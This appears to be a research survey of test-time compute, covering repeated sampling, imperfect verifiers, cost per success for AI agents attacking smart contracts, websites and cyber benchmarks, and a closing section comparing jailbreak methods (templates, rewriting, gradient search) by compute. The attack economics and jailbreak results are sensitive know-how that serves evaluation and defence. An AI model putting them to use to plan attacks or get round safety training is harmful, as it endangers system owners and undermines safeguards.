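McFadyen and colleagues used their logged attempts to compare the two allocations. For a total budget of B tokens, they cut off ten attempts at B/10 tokens each and counted a task as solved if any of the ten had submitted a correct answer by then. They compared the resulting success rate with the average for one attempt with the full budget. On HealthBench, which awards partial scores, they counted a response as a success if it scored above the median.

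| Benchmark | Total budget | One attempt | Ten attempts | Gain, in points | Budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
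| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

The two benchmarks with large gains consist of questions that a model can answer without tools. On the other three, the model has to run commands and build on the results, and an attempt with a tenth of the budget often ends before the model makes real progress. Splitting the budget helps only if each attempt is long enough to finish the task. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is too small to rely on, because with six models and 12 problems it amounts to two more solved problems out of 72.

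The large gains probably overstate the benefit of splitting the budget, because the comparison equalises token limits, not tokens used. On HealthBench, nearly every attempt ended before reaching its token limit because the model kept repeating its answer. One attempt with a limit of 10 million tokens may therefore have used only a small part of them, and ten attempts could have used up to ten times as many tokens as one. The comparison is fairer at small budgets, where attempts are more likely to reach their limits. Ten attempts overtook one at small budgets on both question benchmarks, so some of the advantage is probably real, though a user would still need a verifier to benefit from it.

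On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several short attempts. The rank correlation between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench, although six models are too few for a precise estimate. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often make better use of a long attempt. Newer models are also more reliable, so retrying helps them less.

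However, long attempts are not always the best use of a budget for recent models. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let agents based on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B work for 12 hours on a machine-learning task scored out of 100. The average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12, so the better of two 6-hour attempts beat one 12-hour attempt.

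### A small model many times or a large model once?

Much of the work on this question began in 2024. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, its term for pass@k over a whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, coverage for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

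Brown and colleagues also compared models at equal FLOPs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80. One attempt per fault with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempts.

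In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues used the estimated difficulty of each question to choose between searching for new answers and revising old ones. Wu, Sun and colleagues studied how best to use a given amount of computation to solve problems in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024). In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues credit both papers with showing that extra inference compute can be more effective than a larger model on many tasks.

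Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, so a single attempt now includes much of the exploration that once required many samples. Researchers have also begun to consider the choice of a small model when planning training. Roberts and colleagues asked how to allocate computation if the developer knows that users will sample repeatedly. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, and drawing k samples takes about 2Nk FLOPs per token of output. They looked for the N, D and k that give the highest pass@k within separate limits on training and inference compute.

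Chinchilla scaling, a widely used rule, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under the study's limits, a model with 455 million parameters gets about 9 billion training tokens, close to that rule, but only two samples. A model with 37 million parameters gets about 115 billion training tokens and 27 samples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, the small model scored 49.9%, while the 455-million-parameter model, the best of those that followed the rule, scored 27.3%. Smaller models trained for longer scored higher on all eight tasks, but every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and some scores were below 2%.

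### Attempts that share what they learn

Agents working independently repeat each other's mistakes and cannot use each other's discoveries. Wang and colleagues tested a compromise in which agents share notes on a forum within small teams, but the teams work independently. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips, writing formal proofs and developing a browser exploit. An automatic scorer rated every solution, and only the best one counted. With 100 agents working for 12 hours each, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that setup.

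The explanation starts from the expected best of n independent scores. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

μ + σ × a_n,

where a_n is about 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. On the machine-learning task, separate agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The teams give up some of the benefit of having many samples, but their higher mean more than makes up for it. A single team of 100 gets no benefit from selection at all. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks.

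Wang and colleagues also compared the Qwen teams with OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol at equal dollar cost. The teams won on four of eight tasks. The researchers priced Qwen by hardware time and Sol by tokens. Sol's price may therefore include a profit margin that Qwen's does not, so this even result may overstate how well the Qwen teams perform at equal cost.

### Choosing an answer without a verifier

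Majority voting, a common method when no test can identify the right answer, samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared it with three alternatives. "First finish" selects the shortest answers and "last finish" the longest, and both take a vote if they select several. Beam search extends a few partial answers at a time and keeps those with the highest probability under the model. The study covered eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, which generated over 30 billion tokens on GPQA Diamond and three sets of AIME problems.

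No method was best for every model. Beam search was never worth the extra compute, since accuracy stayed the same or fell as it kept more partial answers. Choosing the longest answers was no better than taking a vote among all the answers, which uses the same compute. The effect of choosing the shortest answer depended on the model, as these examples with eight samples per question show.

| Model and method | Reported tokens per question | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, part I | AIME 2025, part II |
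|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, majority vote | 106,000 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| QwQ-32B, first to finish | 10,400 | 66.2% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, majority vote | 89,600 | 69.2% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, first to finish | 3,900 | 63.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

QwQ-32B lost relatively little accuracy, while Qwen3-32B lost 50 points on AIME 2024. Agarwal and colleagues attribute such differences to training. Some models reason well only briefly, while others can sustain long reasoning on hard problems.

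The reported token savings look too large. QwQ-32B's shortest answer averaged about 9,600 tokens. If eight attempts run side by side until the first one finishes, they generate about 77,000 tokens, not the reported 10,400. The method would then save about a quarter of the tokens instead of nine-tenths, although it would still answer the user much sooner.

For large budgets, the paper recommends majority voting over many samples for every type of model, and its results support that. For small budgets, it recommends a single answer from models that sustain long reasoning and, for other models, the first answer to finish among many attempts. Running many attempts to keep one answer hardly suits a small budget if the discarded tokens count towards it.

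### Can longer reasoning make answers worse?

Zhou and colleagues controlled how long two open-weight, 32-billion-parameter models reasoned. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the token limit, they forced it to answer. On 60 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 53.8% with 8,000, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000.

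Doubling the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens added only 1.1 points, which is good evidence of diminishing returns. The evidence that larger budgets reduce accuracy is weak, because the fall of 0.9 points after 12,000 tokens is about half a problem out of 60. The paper also reports that, at high budgets, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. But its counts imply a net gain of 111 correct answers between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, which is impossible with 60 problems and one answer to each.

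Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long answers to the same questions. On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 61% of its short answers and 48% of its long ones right, while Qwen3-32B got 22% and 45% right. These results show that a single length limit is unlikely to suit all models. They don't show that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the problem.

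The best limit also depends on how hard the problem is. On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. Spending 7,500 tokens on each of the easiest problems therefore wastes most of those tokens.

### Spending more on some questions than others

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, treat a set of questions as competing for one budget. They put a price λ on each sample and choose, for every question, the number of samples b that maximises

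accuracy(b) − λ × b.

Suppose that drawing four samples instead of one raises accuracy from 40% to 70% on one question and from 90% to 93% on another. If λ, the average gain required per extra sample, is 5 points, the three extra samples must add at least 15 points, so only the first question gets them. If the total number of samples exceeds the budget, the researchers raise λ until it fits.

This calculation requires accuracies that nobody knows in advance for a new question, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the right number of samples from features such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty in one quick response. Using majority voting on MATH problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.2% when the classifier allocated an average of two samples per question, against 51.7% when every question got two. With perfect knowledge of the accuracies, it would have scored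 57.1%.

The baseline is weak, however, because two answers can only agree or tie, so voting between them is no better than taking one answer. The headline gain of 12.8%, for Qwen2.5-7B, also comes from comparing a method that used 2.58 samples on average with a baseline that used 2.00. When both used about two samples, the gain was about 10%.

A simpler approach gives every question a few attempts and then continues only with the unsolved ones. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) also adds the model's answers to similar questions to the prompt when it retries an unsolved question. This solved more questions than uniform sampling on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. In the main experiments, though, the method used an answer key to decide when a question was solved. The token comparison also counts mainly output tokens, although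 the added examples make the input longer.

### What an imperfect verifier costs

The allocation formula assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes. Real verifiers, such as incomplete test suites or other language models, accept some wrong answers. Extra attempts therefore give the system more chances to accept a wrong answer as well as to find a right one.

Iyengar derives the effect for a system that submits a random answer from those that the verifier accepts, and submits nothing if it accepts none. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The verifier accepts any given attempt with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After n attempts, the chance that the system has submitted a right answer is

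(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at τp/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table gives the result for p = 5% and a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Wrong answers accepted | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 66% | 84% | 84% |
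| 5% | 5% | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

When wrong answers are 19 times as common as right ones, a verifier that rejects 95% of wrong answers still lets through about one for every right answer. This limits the accuracy that resampling can reach, and the limit is lower for weaker models because they produce more wrong answers per right one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that when the verifier is imperfect, no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

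If wrong answers do damage, the best number of attempts can be small. Stroebl and colleagues found that it was often below ten. This is partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, and the verifier accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The system soon submits an answer to most of the solvable tasks, and further attempts then mostly produce wrong answers to the impossible ones. If the harm from a wrong answer is half the value of a right one, the best number of attempts is 11. If the harm equals the value, the best number is one.

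Checking each answer several times may not solve the problem, because verifiers make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote among repeated checks lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

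Since no fixed rule handles all these cases, Iyengar proposes measuring p, τ and f on a small set of tasks with known answers and using them to choose the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking. On new tasks, this came within 0.8 points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The method typically needs 8 to 64 attempts at each trial task, so it best suits users with many similar tasks to run.

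## What does one success cost, and when does a low success rate still matter?

An agent that succeeds in only 1% of attempts can still be useful. If each attempt costs $1 and the user can tell when one has worked, a success costs about $100 on average. Irregular made this argument in December 2025 and proposed that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

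### How to calculate it

Suppose attempts are independent, cost C on average and succeed with probability p, and the user stops at the first success. The user always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user then faces the same expected cost as at the start. The expected cost E therefore satisfies

E = C + (1 − p) × E, so E = C/p.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this formula to compare language models, and treat the cost as infinite when p is zero. The measure is older than language models. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, trace it back to 1997 in research on optimisation algorithms. They write it in a form that separates successes from failures:

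E = C_s + ((1 − p)/p) × C_f,

where C_s is the average cost of a successful attempt, C_f is the average cost of a failed one, and (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before the first success.

Irregular calculated the cost per success for a leading model on two of its hacking challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
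|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

In the network challenge, a failed attempt cost about $41.60 on average, and about 23 attempts failed for every success. Failures therefore account for more than 99% of the $965 cost per success. Successful attempts are cheaper because the model stops once it reaches the goal, while failed attempts often run to the turn limit. That limit was 1,000 turns in the network challenge and 100 in the cryptography challenge, which partly explains the difference in cost between the two challenges.

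The formula assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. If a person spent $5 worth of time checking each attempt at the cryptography challenge, one success would cost another $294. METR recommends counting all such costs, including the cost of running experiments, as well as the cost of inference.

A single cost per success for several tasks can also mislead. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and an agent succeeds 50% of the time on one task and 1% of the time on another. A success costs $2 on the first and $100 on the second. One attempt at each costs $2 and produces 0.51 successes on average, so the pooled cost per success is $3.92, but nearly all of those successes are on the easy task. Averaging the two costs gives $51, but this average becomes infinite if the agent never solves one of the tasks. Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each task to a model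 or a human expert, whichever is cheaper.

### How much money does a user need?

The expected cost is an average, and an unlucky user will need more. When p is small, a user who has enough money for 1/p attempts has only about a 63% chance of success. To have a 95% chance, the user must be able to afford n attempts, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The budget is therefore about 3C/p, or three times the expected cost. For the cryptography challenge it comes to 175 attempts and about $667. Most users would not spend it all, since they stop at the first success, and their average spending would be about $213. The ratio is lower when p is large. At p = 50%, a 95% chance takes five attempts, 2.5 times the expected two.

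Two agents with the same expected cost per success can need very different budgets. An agent that always succeeds for $200 and one that succeeds 1% of the time at $2 per attempt both cost an average of $200 per success. A user with $200 is certain to succeed with the first agent, but would need about $600 for a 95% chance with the second. A user with only $20 can't succeed with the first agent, but has about a 10% chance with the second. For similar reasons, *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013) warns against comparing randomised algorithms by their average running time alone.

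### What can an evaluator conclude from no successes?

After n failed attempts, an evaluator can reject any value of p that would make so many failures less than 5% likely. The remaining values go up to about 3/n. If the attempts cost S in total, each cost S/n, so the expected cost per success is at least

(S/n)/(3/n) = S/3,

with 95% confidence. After $10,000 of failures, a success probably costs at least $3,300. After $2 of failures, the bound is only 67 cents.

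Irregular treats zero successes as a sign that the model has probably reached the limit of its capability, but spending $10,000 evenly on 100 unsolved tasks gives a lower bound of only $33 on the cost of one success at each task. The bound applies only to the agent and cut-off that the evaluator used, and it should not be used as an estimate of the cost, which may be infinite.

A common way of calculating confidence intervals is to repeatedly resample a model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this method and warns that the intervals can be too narrow when the success rate is close to 0% and there are few attempts. If all ten attempts fail, every resample also contains ten failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whereas the calculation above allows success rates of up to 26%.

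One or two successes also give only an imprecise estimate of the cost. Irregular's article doesn't give the number of attempts behind its rates, but 4.16% is consistent with one success in 24. If so, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success ranges from about $190 to $38,000. Hansen and colleagues point out that even four successes in 15 attempts do not differ significantly from none in 15.

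### When should an attempt stop?

The cost per success depends on how long the evaluator lets a failing attempt run. For a cut-off τ, it is

E(τ) = (expected spending up to τ) / (chance of success by τ).

The numerator uses the actual cost of attempts, so an attempt that succeeds early adds only the cost up to that point. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (Scaman, 2023) credits the formula to Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, who showed in 1993 that using the best cut-off for every attempt costs no more on average than any plan that varies the cut-off.

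For example, suppose 1% of attempts succeed at a cost of $1, another 9% at $2, 10% at $5, 5% at $10 and 5% at $50. The other 70% never succeed and run until the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Success rate | Average spending per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% | $1.00 | $100.00 |
| $2 | 10% | $1.99 | $19.90 |
| $5 | 20% | $4.69 | $23.45 |
| $10 | 25% | $8.69 | $34.76 |
| $50 | 30% | $38.69 | $128.97 |

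Raising the cut-off from $2 to $5 costs an extra $2.70 per attempt and adds ten successes per hundred attempts, or $27 for each extra success. This is more than the average of $19.90 per success at the $2 cut-off, so the average cost per success rises. The $50 cut-off gives the highest success rate, but each success costs more than six times as much as with the $2 cut-off.

In their joint study, AISI and Irregular plotted such curves for some of their difficult hacking challenges, and in both cases the cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased. It is high at low limits because few attempts have time to succeed, and it rises again at high limits because more of the money goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake, is following a dead end, or faces a problem it can't solve. AISI therefore suggests calculating the cost at several limits, because a single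 generous limit can make success look more expensive than it would be for someone who gives up sooner.

If every successful attempt in Irregular's network challenge cost about $7.15, stopping all attempts at that point would reduce the cost per success from $965 to about $172. But that cut-off is chosen after seeing which attempts succeeded, and the next success might cost more.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce known faults in the Linux kernel. In one of its two configurations, the most expensive success cost $14.30 and the most expensive failure $31.30. The longest failure ran for five hours, but a one-hour limit would have prevented only two successes in that configuration and none in the other.

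A cut-off that is too low can be worse than none. In the table, any limit below $1 would prevent every success, and *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) warns of the same problem when restarting algorithms in general. A user with no earlier results can start with short attempts and make each one longer than the last. Scaman shows that if each attempt is a third longer, the expected total cost is at most eight times the median cost of a success. This guarantee applies only if at least half of attempts would eventually succeed if left to run.

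### When is a low success rate enough?

If a success is worth V to an attacker, repeated attempts pay when V is greater than C/p, or equivalently when

p > C/V.

If an attempt costs $1 and a success earns $10,000, an attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.01%. Irregular argues that this kind of calculation suits attackers who can try many targets, retry after failures and expect little punishment. A defender has to find the real threats among many failed attacks and ordinary traffic.

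Cheap attempts can also change which targets are worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that developing an exploit by hand costs about the same no matter how many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. If agents reduce that cost, small and poorly maintained systems become worth attacking too.

Irregular also describes where its measure fails. When detection has serious consequences, or a failed attempt ends the attacker's access, the chance of success within a few tries matters more than the cost. Costs also differ between attackers, since some have better tools than the evaluator and others cannot reproduce the evaluator's scaffold. Active defences can change the success rate and the cost, and prices fall over time. Irregular recommends adding a safety margin for attackers who can succeed more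 cheaply than the evaluator.

### Two successes in 2,849 attempts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research training programmes, measured the costs and revenue of hacking smart contracts. These are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, so a successful attack has a direct dollar value. The researchers worked only in simulation, using SCONE-bench, their benchmark of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts, worth $550.1 million in simulated funds. This total doesn't show whether such attacks would be profitable, because the researchers selected contracts they knew were vulnerable.

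To estimate profit, researchers ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts, using criteria that included public source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract, which cost $1.22 on average and $3,476 in total. It found two exploits, a success rate of 0.07%. The total cost came to $1,738 per exploit found, and each exploit brought in $1,847 on average, for an average profit of $109.

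That is only just above break-even. Each attempt cost $1.22 and the average exploit was worth $1,847, so the success rate had to exceed 0.066% to make a profit. The larger exploit was worth about $2,500, so the other was worth about $1,200. The table shows how the total profit would change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | $3,476 | $3,694 | +$218 |
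| The agent finds only the larger exploit | $3,476 | about $2,500 | about −$980 |
| The agent finds only the smaller exploit | $3,476 | about $1,200 | about −$2,280 |
| The attacker rules out half the contracts and still finds both exploits | $1,738 | $3,694 | +$1,956 |
| Attempts cost a fifth as much | $695 | $3,694 | +$2,999 |

With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the cost of an exploit runs from about $480 to $14,400. The revenue is just as uncertain, because two of the 19 vulnerabilities that agents exploited in the benchmark's more recent contracts accounted for 92% of the money. Revenue also depends on timing, since the larger of the two new exploits could have earned nearly $19,000 a few months earlier.

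The costs include only GPT-5's fees, not the work of building the agent, transaction fees, or the risk and expense of hiding stolen money. The total profit of $218 would pay for less than two hours of a software engineer's time at $120 an hour. The simulation also started the agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency. A real attacker would have to own or borrow any large sum that an exploit needed up front.

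Events on the live blockchain support the finding that the flaws were exploitable, but also show that an attacker would have had competition. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, someone else used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer recovered the money exposed by the other flaw. An attacker can take the money only once, so scanning the same contracts again would not bring in another $3,694.

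Xiao and colleagues regard their costs as a rough upper bound, because attackers could use clues such as a contract's history to skip unpromising targets. They expect costs to fall as models improve and tokens get cheaper, and they report that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds over four generations of Claude models. That reduction is of limited importance, because most of the money in the scan went on contracts where the agent found nothing. The study shows that a fully automated attack could roughly cover its model fees in late 2025, but it is weak evidence that such an attack would make a profit after all costs. If the cost of a given capability has since fallen five- to tenfold a year, that would have added far more to an attacker's profit than the $109 margin.

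### The cheapest attacker was not the cheapest defender

In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* compared agents on attack and defence, with a limit of $2.10 per task for most models. In the attack tests, each model attempted each of 39 Cybench challenges three times.

| Model | Success rate | Attempts refused, out of 117 | Published cost per solve | Recalculated cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
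| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 | $0.14 |

The published costs per solved challenge appear to be three times too high, because the cost of all three rounds was divided by the average number of challenges solved in one round. The $94.58 reported for Opus 4.8 appears to cover all three rounds, since spreading it over only 39 attempts would give an average of $2.43 per attempt, which is more than the limit. Dividing the published costs by three doesn't change the ranking of the models.

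GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success and by far the lowest success rate in the table. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, which cost almost nothing, and succeeded on the other 11. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate in a new run was 87.2%, although other conditions may also have changed. A model that refuses most attempts can therefore have a low cost per success, so readers also need its success rate and number of refusals.

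With a limit of $0.80, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have succeeded 89 times, at a cost of $0.34 per success. The full limit added 12 successes at about $1.54 each. An attacker who can choose among many targets would do better to stop at $0.80, while one who needs to break into a particular system might well pay for the longer attempts.

In the defensive test, BOTS v1, agents answer 31 questions about records of simulated attacks on a company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points at a published cost of $2.98 per 1,000 points, and GPT-5.5 earned 81.0% at $6.76. These costs probably contain the same error, but the comparison between models still holds. Opus cost 2.7 times as much as GPT-5.5 per successful attack but less than half as much per defensive point.

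Extra spending helped less in defence than in attack. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Extra spending on Cybench often pays for more exploration and recovery from mistakes, while on BOTS it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important evidence.

A new incident would probably cost more to investigate than these defensive costs suggest. BOTS v1 is an old public dataset, and Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points from the questions alone, without the company's records. The test also gives agents hints after wrong answers, and the costs exclude the time a human analyst would need to check the work.

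### Searching for a target raises the cost

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten simulated websites, each with a vulnerability based on a real case. The models solved nine, at an expected cost per success below $1 for six and between $1 and $10 for the other three. On those three, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of attempts, and the companies suggest four or five attempts would probably be enough. At a 30% success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

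In these tests, the researchers pointed each agent at one vulnerable site. When they instead gave agents the domain that hosted all the challenges, the agents solved fewer and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested superficial problems instead of following up promising leads.

Even the wider search cost $1 to $10 per success, while companies had paid rewards of $2,000 to $27,500 for reports of some of the original vulnerabilities. An attacker could not expect to keep the difference as profit, because every challenge contained a flaw and a hidden text that proved success. An attacker searching the internet would also pay for attempts on secure sites, as in the smart-contract scan, and for checking false alarms. In one real investigation, an agent worked for about an hour without finding how an attacker had got in, while a person found it in about five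 minutes.

### Newer figures

The scaffold can change the cost per success much more than the success rate. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4-Pro in several scaffolds on the same ten vulnerability-finding tasks. The model solved all ten with OpenCode for $8.58, or $0.86 each. It solved five with the Cybench agent for $49.34, or $9.87 each. The success rate differed by a factor of two and the cost per success by a factor of more than 11.

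Some researchers report the inverse measure, successes per $1,000. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) uses it to evaluate a system of parallel open-weight agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 tasks in which an agent must turn a vulnerability into a working attack. The system produced 18.94 exploits per $1,000 with GLM-5.2 (about $53 each) and 8.64 with GLM-5.3 (about $116 each), compared with 4.19 for GPT-5.5 (about $239 each). The scaffold may explain part of the advantage. The benchmark's own paper, *ExploitGym* (2026), notes that its results come from one attempt per task with limits on time and cost, so further attempts might solve more.

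System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, seldom include the cost per success. Irregular named two exceptions in 2025, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Its later evaluations for OpenAI compare costs without giving dollar amounts. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

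Sol also solved 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, where agents attack current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Its successes included previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database system and several mobile phone models. A success rate below 10% matters more here than on a practice exercise, because an attacker could use one such exploit against many systems until their owners install a fix.

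## How do jailbreak success rates compare when attacks get equal budgets?

Jailbreaks get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Template attacks insert a harmful request into a fixed set of prewritten texts, and random-variation attacks submit many slightly altered copies of it. In rewriting attacks, a second model rewords the request after each failure. Gradient-based search uses the target model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text would make the target more likely to comply.

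Attacks that run for the same number of steps can use very different amounts of compute. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculated that one step of a widely used gradient-based search takes as many FLOPs as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens, while one step of a rewriting attack is equivalent to generating 35 such responses.

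Researchers have compared attacks by FLOPs since at least 2024, when the first version of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) appeared. A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do, and this one includes the attacker's total FLOPs. The paper plots how the success of five attacks changes with total FLOPs, but each attack kept its own stopping rule, so the curves end at different budgets.

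### Risk-compute curves

In June 2026, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues developed the approach further in *Risk Under Pressure*. They measure the compute for each step as the total FLOPs used by every model involved: the target, the second model in rewriting attacks, and the judge, another language model that decides whether a response is harmful. They estimate all FLOPs at two per parameter per token. Gradient-based search uses the most compute per step because it runs the target on 128 candidate texts and also calculates gradients.

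An attack gets up to ten steps per request and stops as soon as the judge accepts a response as harmful. For each limit of λ steps, the researchers calculate

R(λ) = the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps, and

C(λ) = the average FLOPs spent per request within λ steps.

The risk-compute curve plots R against C as the limit rises. It resembles a success-budget curve, except that the horizontal axis shows the average compute used instead of the maximum allowed per attempt. "Compute to 50% risk" is the value of C at the first limit where R reaches 50%. Up to half of the requests are still unsolved at that point, so the expected compute per success can be twice that value.

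The study covers template attacks, rewriting attacks and gradient-based search on open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests come from the benchmarks HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). For HarmBench, the table gives the compute to 50% risk in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs), with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Target | Gradient-based search | Rewriting | Templates |
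|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
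| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
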